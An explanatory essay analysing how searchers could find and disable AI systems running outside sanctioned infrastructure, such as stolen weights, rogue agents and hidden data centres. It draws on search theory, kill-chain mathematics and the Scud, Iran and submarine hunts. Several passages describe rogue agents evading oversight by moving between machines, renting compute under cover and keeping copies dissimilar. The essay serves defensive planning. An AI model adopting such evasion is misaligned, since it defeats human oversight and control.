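# How hard would it be to find and disable AI systems running outside sanctioned infrastructure?

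## What would have to be found, and how a hunt works

An AI system runs outside sanctioned infrastructure when the owner of the computers it runs on, or an authority with a say over them, does not know about it or has not permitted it. For example, thieves could copy a company's model and run it on their own machines. A software agent could keep running after the people responsible for it tried to stop it. A state that had signed a treaty limiting AI could leave a data centre off its declaration. The chances of finding and disabling such a system would depend mostly on what it needs in order to run and what traces it leaves in meeting those needs.

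Much of the practical knowledge about hunts like this comes from earlier hunts for missile launchers, submarines, ships and malicious software. The theory dates from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to detect hostile submarines (*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, 2026). The mathematics can be applied to AI fairly easily, but it is harder to find the right numbers to put into it.

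A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers, and for a leading model it takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to produce answers, and one copy can do that on far less hardware. What a searcher should look for therefore depends on whether the target is training or inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting each one as a separate capacity that a government might need. It argues that if dangerous systems already exist, measures aimed at training become less relevant and governance has to focus on inference.

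AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one equals a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

### The three targets

Copied weights need only storage. A drive in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no traffic, so it has almost no signature (traces a searcher could detect). Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a searcher who finds one copy learns little about how many others exist. But the file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. Barnett and colleagues think it becomes very challenging to prevent the use of powerful weights once malicious actors or the public have them. They list six measures for limiting the spread of models and algorithms, such as better security and limits on open release, and none involves recovering a copy.

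A rogue agent is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running without permission from anyone entitled to give it. It needs chips, power and a network connection, and usually money to pay for them. Each of these can leave a record with somebody, such as a payment, a login or a pattern of traffic. The agent may be renting its machines from a cloud company that takes it for an ordinary customer. It can also move to another machine in roughly the time it takes to copy its files there and start them up.

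Unreported compute means AI chips or data centres missing from the records of the authority that is supposed to know about them. It needs buildings, power, cooling and staff, and it rarely moves. Larger sites are easier to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that searchers could detect most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, while 100 fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

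These targets overlap. A rogue agent with its own copy of a model is running copied weights on somebody's chips, and if those chips are unreported, the same machine fits all three descriptions. A searcher can start with whichever part is easiest to trace. Stolen weights that nobody could trace on a disk may become findable once they are in use, because running a model uses power and incurs bills.

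### The kill chain

Military planners call the process of finding and attacking a target the kill chain, and the US Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same steps describe a hunt for software reasonably well, although the "engage" step is usually a takedown, a coordinated operation to seize or cut off the servers, domains or accounts the software depends on.

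| Step | Missile launcher | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A radar picks up a vehicle | A cloud company notices odd payments or traffic |
| Fix | Establish where it is and that it is a launcher | Establish which machines it runs on and that it is no ordinary customer's program |
| Track | Keep it in view as it drives | Follow it as it copies itself elsewhere |
| Target | Choose the aircraft and weapon | Settle who has the legal power and technical means to act |
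| Engage | Strike it | Carry out the takedown |
| Assess | Check that the wreck is the launcher | Check that no copy is still running |

Every step depends on the one before. If trackers lose a target, the chain breaks and the process has to go back to an earlier step, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a weighted coin toss that takes place only if all the earlier tosses came up heads. The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. In the paper's worked example, the first three steps each succeed 90% of the time and the last three 80%, so the whole chain succeeds 37% of the time (0.9³ × 0.8³ = 0.373). Those inputs are illustrative rather than measured, but any long chain can fail often even when each step usually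 works. To finish a six-step chain nine times in ten, a hunter needs each step to work more than 98% of the time.

The last step, damage assessment, differs slightly from the others because a strike can destroy a target without anyone being able to confirm it. In the same example, the hunters hit the target 47% of the time and know they have hit it 37% of the time. Damage assessment can also report a kill that didn't happen. In the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud missile launchers, aircrews and special forces claimed about 100 kills, but *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (Kipphut, 2003) reports no technical evidence that they destroyed even one. This kind of error is serious because it ends the search for a target that is still working.

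Multiplying the steps' probabilities ignores how long the steps take. In *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics*, Rice (2022) calculates the chance of completing the first five steps while the target is exposed. Each step takes a random length of time, and the chance of finishing it within time t is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that step gets done. In Rice's example, the steps take an average of 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes, or nine minutes in total. But Rice's equation gives only a 57% chance of finishing all five within nine minutes, and about 18% within five. An 80% chance requires a window of about 12.3 minutes.

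Rice also found that speeding up the search, the slowest step, helps most when the window is long. When the window is under about ten minutes, cutting a few seconds from engaging, the quickest step, raises the chance of success more than cutting the same few seconds from the search.

For software, the fourth step may well be the difficult one. Suppose an agent can move to a new machine every ten minutes, and getting the legal authority to cut it off takes a day on average. On Rice's assumptions, the chance of getting that authority within ten minutes is about 0.7%, however good the sensors are. The hunter would have to get the authority in advance or find a way to stop the agent from moving.

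### Searching an area

For the "find" step there is a standard formula, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman derived for the US Navy in the 1940s:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

- P is the probability of detecting the target.
- W is the sweep width, the width of the strip that the sensor effectively searches as it moves along.
- v is the searcher's speed.
- t is the time spent searching while the target is there to be seen.
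- A is the area in which the target might be.

*The Theory of Search* (U.S. Coast Guard, 1996) derives the chance of detection by dividing the searcher's path into n pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of Wvt/n, where W is the sweep width, v the searcher's speed and t the search time. It therefore misses a target placed at random in a region of area A with probability 1 − Wvt/(nA). If the pieces are placed independently, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − Wvt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−Wvt/A) as n grows. The ratio Wvt/A is called the coverage. At a coverage of 1, the searcher has swept an area equal to the whole region, but the chance of detection is only 63% because a random path crosses some ground more than once.

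In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft searches 75,000 km² of desert for a launcher, flying at 500 km/h with a sensor that covers a strip 2 km wide. In half an hour it sweeps 500 km² and has about a 0.7% chance of detecting the launcher. Ten aircraft would have about a 6% chance. One aircraft would need 52 hours of continuous searching to reach a 50% chance, and ten would need a little over five.

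The target's crew has more control over that half-hour than the searcher has. It is the dwell time, t in the formula, which is how long the target stays in one place or stays exposed. If the launcher drives out, fires and is back under cover within 30 minutes, t cannot exceed 30 minutes however long the aircraft stay up. At such low coverage the chance of detection is almost proportional to t, so a crew that learns to do the job in 15 minutes roughly halves that chance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* describes enemies who had learned to limit how long they and their weapons were in sight.

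The searcher's best response is usually to shrink the search area, A. If a tip or a launch flash narrows the 75,000 km² to 750, one aircraft searching for the same half-hour has a 49% chance of finding the target. That is about a seventyfold improvement, far more than anyone could get by adding aircraft.

The formula depends on strong assumptions: the target is equally likely to be anywhere in A, the searcher's path is random, and the sensor detects everything within half a sweep width on either side and nothing beyond. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, showed that the derivation is not quite consistent, because it needs stretches of the path to be independent of each other however short they are, and a real searcher cannot jump from place to place. Shubert modelled the searcher as a continuous random walk along a line and found that the chance of detection at first grows with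 the square root of time, not in direct proportion to time as in Koopman's formula.

The U.S. Coast Guard uses the random-search formula only as a minimum for what an organised search should achieve. A perfect sensor flown in parallel tracks would find everything at a coverage of 1. In the desert example the choice of tracks makes no practical difference, because at a coverage of 0.007 both parallel and random tracks give 0.7%. An organised search can also fall below the minimum. The Coast Guard, which looks for survivors at sea who want to be found, warns that a search pattern designed for a stationary object can do worse than random searching if the object moves.

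The formula also assumes that the target is inside A. The Coast Guard therefore multiplies two probabilities, the chance that the object is in the area searched and the chance of detecting it if it is there. The same two probabilities show how much an unsuccessful search reveals. If there is a 60% chance that the object is in an area, and a search would detect it there 75% of the time, there is a 15% chance that the object is there and the search misses it, and a 40% chance that it is elsewhere. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the object is in the searched area therefore falls from 60% to about 27%. The fall is smaller when the search was less likely to detect the object. A search has almost no chance of detecting a file on a disconnected drive, so finding nothing is very little evidence that the file is absent.

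For a rogue agent, A becomes the number of machines or accounts that might be hosting it, W times v becomes the number that investigators can check in an hour, and t is still the dwell time. A data centre, at the other extreme, stays in place for years. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves that an optimal search plan's chance of finding a stationary target approaches certainty as the search continues. This result helps only if the searcher would recognise the data centre on seeing it.

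### Look-alikes

The Coast Guard manual separates detection (noticing that something is there) from recognition (working out what it is). Its example is the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up both icebergs and ships. Operators tell them apart by passing over each object twice and computing its course and speed.

Vehicles have been harder to hunt. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, found that wide-area radars could detect moving vehicles but could barely tell military from civilian ones. Imaging sensors could tell a tank from a truck, but they covered only a small area at a time and needed a lot of human attention. They wanted a system that would automatically filter out most false targets before a person looked at anything.

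Look-alikes, innocent objects that resemble the target, can cause most of a sensor's alerts when they far outnumber the target. In another invented case, suppose there are 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, and a sensor recognises 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. It produces 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so any given alert has roughly a 15% chance of being real. By Bayes' rule, that chance depends on how rare the target is as well as on how accurate the sensor is. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18%.

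A second check helps a great deal. If another sensor with the same error rates checks all 118 alerts, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 16 launchers and one innocent vehicle remain. But the two checks together have missed nearly four launchers, and the rest were driving away during the second check. Decoys, which are objects made to be mistaken for the target, can make this method less reliable because their makers try to fool both sensors in the same way, so that the sensors' mistakes are no longer unrelated.

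Small computing sites have to be picked out from a much larger group. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site of 100 H100-equivalents draws about as much power as a mid-size commercial electricity customer, and there are millions of such customers. If 20 hidden sites were among one million customers, the same error rates would produce 18 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. A government could perhaps visit every address on that list in its own territory, though it would be slow, but it is hard to imagine it doing so in another country.

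### One, some or all

Finding every copy of a model is harder than finding one copy or most of them. Suppose there are 20 copies (again an invented number) and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. On average it finds 18. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, the search would need a 99.5% chance of finding each copy.

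This result depends heavily on the assumption that each copy is found or missed independently of the others. If every copy shared one flaw, such as a habit of contacting the same server, a searcher might find either all of them or none, depending on whether they spotted it. The average would still be 18, but the chance of finding every copy would be 90%. A searcher who needs to find all of the copies should therefore look for what they have in common, and whoever is hiding them has good reason to make them differ. The calculation also assumes that no one makes new copies during the search.

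What counts as success depends on the searcher's aim, and different aims are easy to confuse. Finding one copy, perhaps to prove that a treaty partner is cheating or to learn how a rogue agent works, is far easier than finding every copy. A search with an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 copies has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

Suppression aims to limit what the targets do, without necessarily removing them all. The RAND analysts Shaver and Mesic, in *Calculating the Utility of Attacks Against Ballistic Missile Transporter-Erector-Launchers*, worked out how much it can achieve. In their model, a launcher has N missiles, each launch reveals its position, and the attacker then destroys it with probability p. The expected number of missiles fired is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. With ten missiles per launcher, a p of only 0.2 cuts the number fired by about half, and a p of 0.5 cuts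 it by about 80%. They took p as given and agreed that history justifies scepticism towards claims of high values, but argued that modest values would be worth having.

This works because each launch exposes the launcher and the remaining missiles are useless without it, but both conditions can fail. The first missile always gets away, so the hunt helps little if one is enough to do the harm. Shaver and Mesic also note that the obvious countermove is to buy more launchers that share a stock of missiles, which stays usable until the last launcher is gone. A rogue agent that has to spend money or contact other machines to achieve anything is exposed in a similar way, and regular takedowns might keep it busy moving and rebuilding. Stored weights are not exposed at all, and like the shared missiles, they can still be used after a takedown. An agent restarted from a surviving copy has lost its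 machines and perhaps its recent work, but it still has the model.

Some proposals for controlling AI require elimination, which means finding and disabling every unsanctioned system. Koopmanschap and Barten define successful detection of hidden computing capacity as identifying every facility above the permitted size. The 12% calculation applies here, with the added difficulty that the searcher does not know whether there are 20 sites to find, or two, or none. Under this rule, a search that found 18 of 20 sites would fail, whereas finding one would be enough if the aim were only to catch someone cheating.

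## Mobile missile launchers: Iraq in 1991 and later campaigns

In January and February 1991, a US-led coalition spent nearly six weeks searching the Iraqi desert for about three dozen trucks that launched Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly further. The trucks' crews fired 88 of the missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition may not have destroyed any of the launchers, even though it controlled the air, had aircraft to spare, and was searching open country for large vehicles carrying missiles at least 11 metres long.

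The fullest account of the 1991 hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which civilian and military analysts compiled. The case is useful because the hunters had most of the advantages a searcher could want, so it is hard to blame their failure on a lack of effort. They set out to eliminate the launchers, and people still argue about whether they even suppressed them.

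The Allies began a similar hunt in 1943, when they started bombing the sites from which Germany planned to fire V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets at Britain. Kipphut counts 68,913 strike sorties (flights by one aircraft) up to April 1945. Postwar American analysts concluded that attacks on the whole system, including factories, research centres and launch sites, had delayed the weapons by three to six months. The delay kept the missiles from disrupting preparations for the Normandy landings. But German crews switched to small, simple, well-camouflaged launch sites, and in the summer of 1944 they fired just over 80 missiles a day. Allied troops eventually stopped the launches by overrunning the launch areas.

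### What the coalition expected

Coalition commanders thought little of the Scud as a weapon. Only about half of the modified missiles would land within 1.5 to 2 km of the aiming point, and the warheads were small. The U.S. Department of Defense later recorded that Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, called the Scud "a lousy weapon". But Iraq fired the missiles largely for political reasons. If Israel retaliated, the coalition's Arab members might leave, so Washington put great pressure on Horner to stop the launches.

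The coalition's plan concentrated on fixed targets. Iraq had built 28 launch positions at five complexes in its western desert, and planners assumed that these were the main threat to Israel. Coalition aircraft bombed them at the start of the war, but Iraq never fired from them. Kipphut thinks they may have been an elaborate deception. He also points out that in the 1980s Iraq had hit Tehran with missiles fired from its own territory, a distance similar to that between western Iraq and Israeli cities, so planners had reason to expect attacks on Israel from mobile launchers.

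They also assumed that intelligence would give them between one and three hours' warning of a launch. In December 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned them that a dispersed crew would need no more than an hour to launch, that the signs planners were counting on would not exist, and that attacking mobile launchers would be very difficult, if not impossible. A US flight test called Touted Gleem had already shown how hard it was for aircrews to find a launcher deployed in the field. Even so, when the war began, the coalition had no plan to search for the mobile launchers beyond keeping a few fighter-bombers ready on the ground.

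### How the launcher crews hid

General Hazim al-Ayyubi, who commanded Iraq's missile force, described how it prepared to avoid retaliatory strikes in a memoir serialised in an Arabic newspaper. According to the US government's translation, *Iraqi Commander Memoirs on Missiles (4)* (1998), an Iraqi committee estimated in September 1990 that enemy aircraft would take 40 to 50 minutes to hit back after a launch, and enemy missiles 30 to 40. At the time, al-Ayyubi's crews needed 35 to 40 minutes to prepare a modified Scud. He ordered them to train until they could do it in 35, to stay off the radio, to bring only the launcher and missile to the firing point, and to leave as soon as they had fired. He also planned to work at night.

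*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001), a RAND study, puts the Iraqi preparation time even lower, at under half an hour, compared with up to 90 minutes for Soviet crews using the original missile. Whichever figure is right, most of a launcher's time in the open came before the launch, when nobody outside Iraq knew where to look. Once the launch had revealed its position, the crew only had to drive to the nearest hiding place, such as a culvert, a highway underpass or a dry riverbed.

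Coalition sensors had little else to detect. Iraqi crews received orders over buried cables and possibly from couriers, so there were hardly any radio signals to intercept. They fired 71 of the 88 missiles (81%) in darkness and the rest shortly after dawn. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Voices From the War*, F-15E aircrews complained that the Iraqis often waited for cloud instead of launching on clear nights.

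Iraq also used decoys. A Scud launcher gives off heat when its engine or generator is running and shows up well on radar, but the U.S. Air Force survey found that decoys could readily imitate both, with an accuracy that depended on how much their makers spent. Some of Iraq's were high-quality dummies from East Germany. Al-Ayyubi also used dummies as bait for commandos. In an instalment of his memoir released by the CIA, he orders his camouflage unit to set an ambush around some dummy launchers on 9 February, and notes that the units involved came under air attack from 12 to 15 February. If he is right, the dummies also drew air strikes.

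### The search from the air

American early-warning satellites easily detected all 88 launches by their heat, but they gave only approximate locations for launchers that were about to drive away.

In the first days of the war, coalition analysts noticed that the Iraqis always fired the missiles to their maximum range, just over 600 km. Since the analysts also knew the targets, such as Tel Aviv, Haifa and Riyadh, they could work out roughly where the launchers had to be, which narrowed the search considerably. The survey suggests that the Iraqis may have done this because burning all the fuel made the missile more stable as it fell, or because using the same settings every time saved minutes at the firing point. If the second explanation is right, the crews gave away the area they were in by trying to shorten their exposure.

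That still left two large regions, one in the west facing Israel and one in the south-east facing Saudi Arabia. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, gave the area of western Iraq as about 29,000 square miles (75,000 km²), the same area used in the previous section's worked example. F-15E and F-16 aircraft patrolled the two regions at night with radar and infrared sensors. By day, pairs of A-10 attack aircraft flew along the roads while their pilots searched with binoculars. Most patrols stayed at 12,000 to 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft guns, which probably made it harder to tell one truck from another.

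Aircrews on patrol saw 42 launches but could find the target well enough to drop weapons on it in only eight cases (19%), according to the survey's summary report by Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen, excerpted in Frontline's *weapons*. That figure counts attacks, whether or not they hit. These were also the best opportunities of the campaign, because an armed aircraft was already overhead and its crew could see the flash.

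The launchers' speed explains much of this. *Scud War, Round Three*, a 1992 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites Pentagon figures showing that a launcher could be five miles from its launch site within ten minutes, which could leave an aircraft with 78 square miles (about 200 km²) to search. The area grows with the square of the delay, so at the same speed a launcher with a 50-minute start could be anywhere within 40 km, an area of some 5,000 km². In practice crews stayed near roads and hid quickly, for example under bridges, which made the search area smaller but the launcher harder to spot.

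A Scud launcher is an unarmoured truck, and the survey found that ordinary bombs were more than adequate and that laser-guided ones were more accurate than they needed to be. Better bombs would therefore have made almost no difference. Of the stages in the kill chain, "engage" was nearly solved, but "find" worked only when a missile was launched, and "fix" usually failed.

Because aircrews could rarely see a launcher, planners began ordering attacks on places where one might be. Aircraft bombed culverts and overpasses, scattered mines around suspected hiding places, and dropped bombs along roads at set intervals. From 19 February, B-52 bombers released cluster munitions over the launch areas in the hope of hitting something or at least frightening the launcher crews. According to Kipphut, half of the 1,460 strikes against Scud-related targets hit fixed launch sites or structures that might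 have been hiding a launcher, 30% hit factories and other infrastructure, and only 15%, roughly 220, were aimed at launchers that aircrews believed they could see.

The effort totaled 2,493 sorties by the magazine's count. Air Force Chief of Staff Merrill McPeak said it was about three times what he and his colleagues had expected.

### Teams on the ground

Schwarzkopf doubted that soldiers would do any better. He told reporters on 20 January that there was little point in sending people to look for "nine, maybe ten trucks" in an area that size. But British special forces from the Special Air Service (SAS) entered western Iraq that day. When Israel threatened to send its own troops, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney approved an American force as well, which began searching on 7 February.

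Rosenau describes the British ground search for launchers, which former members of the teams have written about freely. Helicopters landed eight-man teams at night, mostly with modified Land Rovers. The men hid by day and searched after dark. One recalled seeing the fireball of a launch from 30 miles away across open desert, and said he could then often guess from the road layout where the launcher would go. Aircrews at 15,000 feet seem to have been unable to do that reliably.

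But the soldiers then had to get the information to strike aircraft. At first they had no agreed procedure and called passing pilots on an emergency radio frequency. Later their reports went to the air operations centre in Riyadh, then to a control aircraft, then to the strike aircraft. Even after these improvements, the bombs arrived at least 50 minutes after a team identified a target. American teams watching the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos in the 1960s had waited 30 to 40 minutes. Some SAS teams got tired of waiting and attacked vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles.

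Searching on the ground was dangerous. Bedouin herders lived throughout the search area and could give a patrol away. Of two teams that chose to go on foot, one saw how flat the ground was and asked the helicopter to fly it back, and the Iraqis captured most of the other.

### How many launchers the coalition destroyed

During the war, aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers and special forces claimed about 20 more, for a total of around 100. Estimates of how many Iraq had, including Kipphut's postwar figure, cluster around 36. The claims therefore came to nearly three times the number of launchers that Iraq probably had.

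Keaney and Cohen concluded that most, and possibly all, of the reports of destroyed launchers came from attacks on decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to the sensors. The crews had generally blown something up. At a press briefing in Riyadh, officers showed a cockpit video of what they said was a mobile launcher being destroyed. Keaney and Cohen thought it was probably a fuel truck.

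Some of the special forces' claims are also doubtful. *Scud War, Round Two* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992) repeated an account that commandos had found preparations for a final barrage of up to 29 missiles, enough to overwhelm Israel's defences, and that the site was destroyed. But firing 29 missiles together would have required about 29 launchers, so Iraq would have had to gather most of its force in one place after a month of dispersal. This is possible, but it fits poorly with what else is known about how the Iraqis operated.

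United Nations inspectors who went into Iraq after the war to dismantle its missile programme said they could find no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher. Rosenau reports that they found 62 complete missiles and 19 launchers still in Iraq's possession. Another source gives ten launchers, and the higher figure may include parts of launchers as well as whole ones. Subtracting 19 from the prewar estimate of 36 does not give a reliable count of the launchers the coalition destroyed, because the inspectors may have missed some and the estimate may have been wrong.

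In *Iraqi Commander Memoirs on Missiles (8)* (1998), al-Ayyubi writes that none of his force's launchers, missiles or even decoys were hit during the war. He is not a neutral witness, and his claim about the decoys is hard to reconcile with the many burning objects in the launch areas. According to the survey, the coalition probably destroyed a few launchers, and the claim that it destroyed none is as unprovable as the claims of success.

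Sixteen months after the war, with inspectors in the country, the Pentagon's spokesman admitted that the department still had no satisfactory count of the launchers destroyed. Anyone hunting rogue AI agents would need to plan for similar uncertainty about how many they had disabled, particularly since a deleted program leaves no wreck to examine.

### Whether the hunt slowed the launches

The Pentagon replied to its critics that the hunt should be judged by whether it had made missiles harder for Iraq to launch, not by the number of launchers destroyed. On the face of it, there was good evidence that it had. Iraq launched about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war and little more than one a day in the remaining 33.

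The survey makes the case more carefully by comparing 1991 with early 1988, when Iraq fired Scuds at Iranian cities and Iran did not try to hunt the launchers. Iraq's average weekly launch rate was about 34% lower in 1991, even though it probably had 30% more missiles. If launches had risen in line with the stock, the rate would have been 1.3 times that of 1988. It was 0.66 times, about half that, so the survey estimates that the hunt roughly halved the number of launches.

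They add some circumstantial evidence:

- Iraqi crews fired 40 of the first 42 missiles in salvos, but 27 of the last 39 singly, as if coordination had become harder.
- In mid-February they began firing from a new area just north of Baghdad, closer to their presumed stockpiles, at a Saudi military base that was presumably a less attractive target than Riyadh.
- Israel's share of the missiles fell from 27 of the 50 fired in the first 12 days to nine of the 28 fired in the last 12.

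General Sir Peter de la Billière, the British commander, similarly argued that special forces had kept the launchers too far from Israel to be effective.

The survey itself raises a serious objection. In 1988, when nobody was hunting launchers, the launch rate followed much the same curve, with a burst at the start, a sharp drop after about two weeks and then a recovery. Crews may have used up the missiles and fuel stored near the launch areas and had to wait for more. If so, most of the drop from five launches a day to one would have happened anyway. Air patrols could still have slowed the resupply, but the survey has no direct evidence of how much.

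The launch dates don't show whether the hunt suppressed firing either. The figures for the first and last 12 days leave only ten launches for the two weeks or so in between, so firing clearly picked up again towards the end. The coalition flew most of its Scud-hunting sorties in the first three weeks, so launches might have recovered because the pressure had eased or because supplies arrived.

The Iraqis were reluctant to fire in daylight, and the survey relies heavily on this as a sign that the crews feared the patrols. They probably did. But in September 1990, four months before the first patrol took off, al-Ayyubi had already proposed working at night. His plan shows that the Iraqis restricted their hours because they expected hostile aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence of any further effect of the hunt itself.

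Some suppression of launches seems likely. An estimate of 50% is hard to defend, because it assumes that Iraq wanted to fire at its 1988 pace and that launches would rise in proportion to the number of missiles in stock. Whatever its size, the reduction fell well short of Washington's goal of stopping missiles from landing on Israel, and Iraq kept launching them until the last days of the war.

An order of 4 February suggests that the air commanders, too, had come to see the task as suppression. It required F-15E crews to stay on patrol until other aircraft relieved them, even if they had no bombs left.

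### Iran in 2026

The 1991 hunt took place 35 years ago, so its results may not reflect what is possible now. The US then had only two aircraft with radar that could track vehicles across a wide area, and both were still in development. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief who later became defence secretary, thought that more of them might have made the hunt far more successful. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley, 2006) describes the billions of dollars the US spent afterwards on precision weapons and on surveillance and reconnaissance craft that could stay over an area for longer.

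These improvements address the right problems. A drone that circles for a day can already be watching when a launcher comes out, and can then follow it. A fast data link could cut the 50-minute delay of 1991 to a few minutes. By the same arithmetic as before, a five-minute delay would shrink the search area a hundredfold.

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a large test of finding and destroying mobile launchers. The two countries controlled the air, and Iran's missile force was one of their main targets. Israel and Iran both had earlier experience, since Israel had struck Iranian launchers in June 2025. By the start of April the US had hit more than 12,300 targets of all kinds. President Trump told Americans that very few rocket launchers were left.

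After five weeks of strikes, US intelligence assessed that about half of Iran's launchers were still intact, according to sources who spoke to CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues for *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israeli officials put the number still operational at only 20 to 25%. Much of the gap arose because Israel left out launchers that strikes had buried or trapped in tunnels, while the US figure may have included them. Both figures could be correct, and which one is more useful depends on how long it takes to dig a launcher out.

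Iran's recovery apparently did not take long. On 8 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports on assessments from early May that the New York Times obtained. They found that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles, and had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites. The White House and the Pentagon rejected the reports. All these figures come from anonymous officials describing secret documents, and the rise from half to 70% could reflect better information or different counting as well as excavation.

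The disagreement continued for months. In June, The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says* quoted Trump's claim to know "almost to the number" what Iran still had. In November, the paper's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that US officials estimated Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had earlier reported a prewar stock of roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles, so the November estimate was 60% to 100% of that number.

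Some of those missiles may be new. According to another estimate from November, Iran could build about 50 a month, or 350 in the seven months after the April ceasefire. Subtracting all 350 from the lowest figure still leaves 1,150 missiles from the original stock, or 46% of it. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such counts could be "extremely low confidence" even with access to all the secret material. These are also counts of missiles, and the November reports don't include a count of launchers.

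Iran was also still attacking. Ben Ari (2026) reported on the Israeli news site ynet that in mid-November it struck a neighbouring country for the second time in 48 hours, and an Israeli official warned that Iran was rearming.

Still, the search for mobile launchers probably went better in 2026 than in 1991. By the least favourable American estimate, Iran lost about 30% of its mobile launchers, at least temporarily, and by the Israeli count, 75 to 80% of all its launchers were out of use in early April. The equivalent figure in 1991 may have been close to zero. The comparison is loose because the reports do not separate launchers caught on the road from those destroyed or trapped at sites that planners already knew about, so it can't show how much drones and data links contributed. Two of CNN's sources said that Iran had managed to fire its launchers and then move them, and compared the difficulty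 of tracking them to the US experience with the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that the US bombed in 2025.

The argument about launch rates came up again. On 19 March Hegseth said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90% since the start of the war. If half of the launchers were intact, each was firing on average at about a fifth of the original rate. On the Israeli count, each was firing at 40 to 50% of the original rate. These figures are rough because the 90% and the launcher counts come from different weeks. But they suggest that many usable launchers were not firing, perhaps because their crews were hiding, could not get out, or were saving missiles for later.

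The 90% fall in launches greatly benefited the people under attack, whatever caused it. But it was weak evidence that launchers had been destroyed, as was the fall from five launches a day to one in 1991. A drop in visible activity by rogue AI agents would likewise be weak evidence that they had been disabled.

### Control of the air, prior intelligence and tunnels

Air superiority made both hunts possible, since slow patrols and circling drones do not survive long against working air defences. It also forced launcher crews to work at night, keep off the radio and spend most of their time hidden, even before anyone found them. But it was not enough to identify a launcher truck. The coalition in 1991 and the US and Israel in 2026 had about as much control of the air as any attacker is likely to get, yet both campaigns left a missile force that could still fire.

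Intelligence gathered beforehand could have saved a lot of searching in 1991. Before the war, analysts had used old satellite pictures to plot surveyed launch points in south-eastern Iraq, but they did the same for the west, the side facing Israel, only after the fighting had started. The Defense Intelligence Agency had separately worked out the likely launch areas from satellite images and terrain, but the people planning the air campaign did not know about this work. The coalition therefore spent its first days, when Iraq fired most heavily, repeating analysis the agency had already done.

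Iran hid launchers in tunnels, which do not move, and by May the Americans could list 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz alone. The main difficulty was reaching the launchers through the rock, rather than finding them. The US had a limited number of bombs that could do this and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so planners chose to block many of the entrances instead of destroying what was inside.

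Blocking a tunnel entrance disables the launchers inside only while the entrance stays blocked, so the US and Israel targeted the bulldozers that Iran was using to reopen the tunnels. They had to keep guarding every entrance for as long as the launchers mattered. The ceasefire ended the strikes, and about a month later Iran could again use 30 of the 33 sites.

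## Submarines and mobile nuclear missiles in the Cold War and after

For part of the Cold War, the US Navy could secretly follow a Soviet missile submarine for an entire patrol, even though the submarine relied mainly on staying hidden for protection and had much of an ocean to hide in. This is probably the best historical evidence that a determined searcher can find well-hidden targets.

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to hit back. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike, and they call an attack on the weapons themselves counterforce. Most academic strategists came to believe that submarines and mobile land missiles made a second strike secure because an attacker could not find them. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote in 1983 that it was "inconceivable" that anyone could covertly trail a whole fleet for long.

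Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that this consensus was seriously overstated, and that US intelligence tracked both submarines and mobile missiles far better than scholars believed. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, since that also depended on factors such as how quickly the Soviets could launch.

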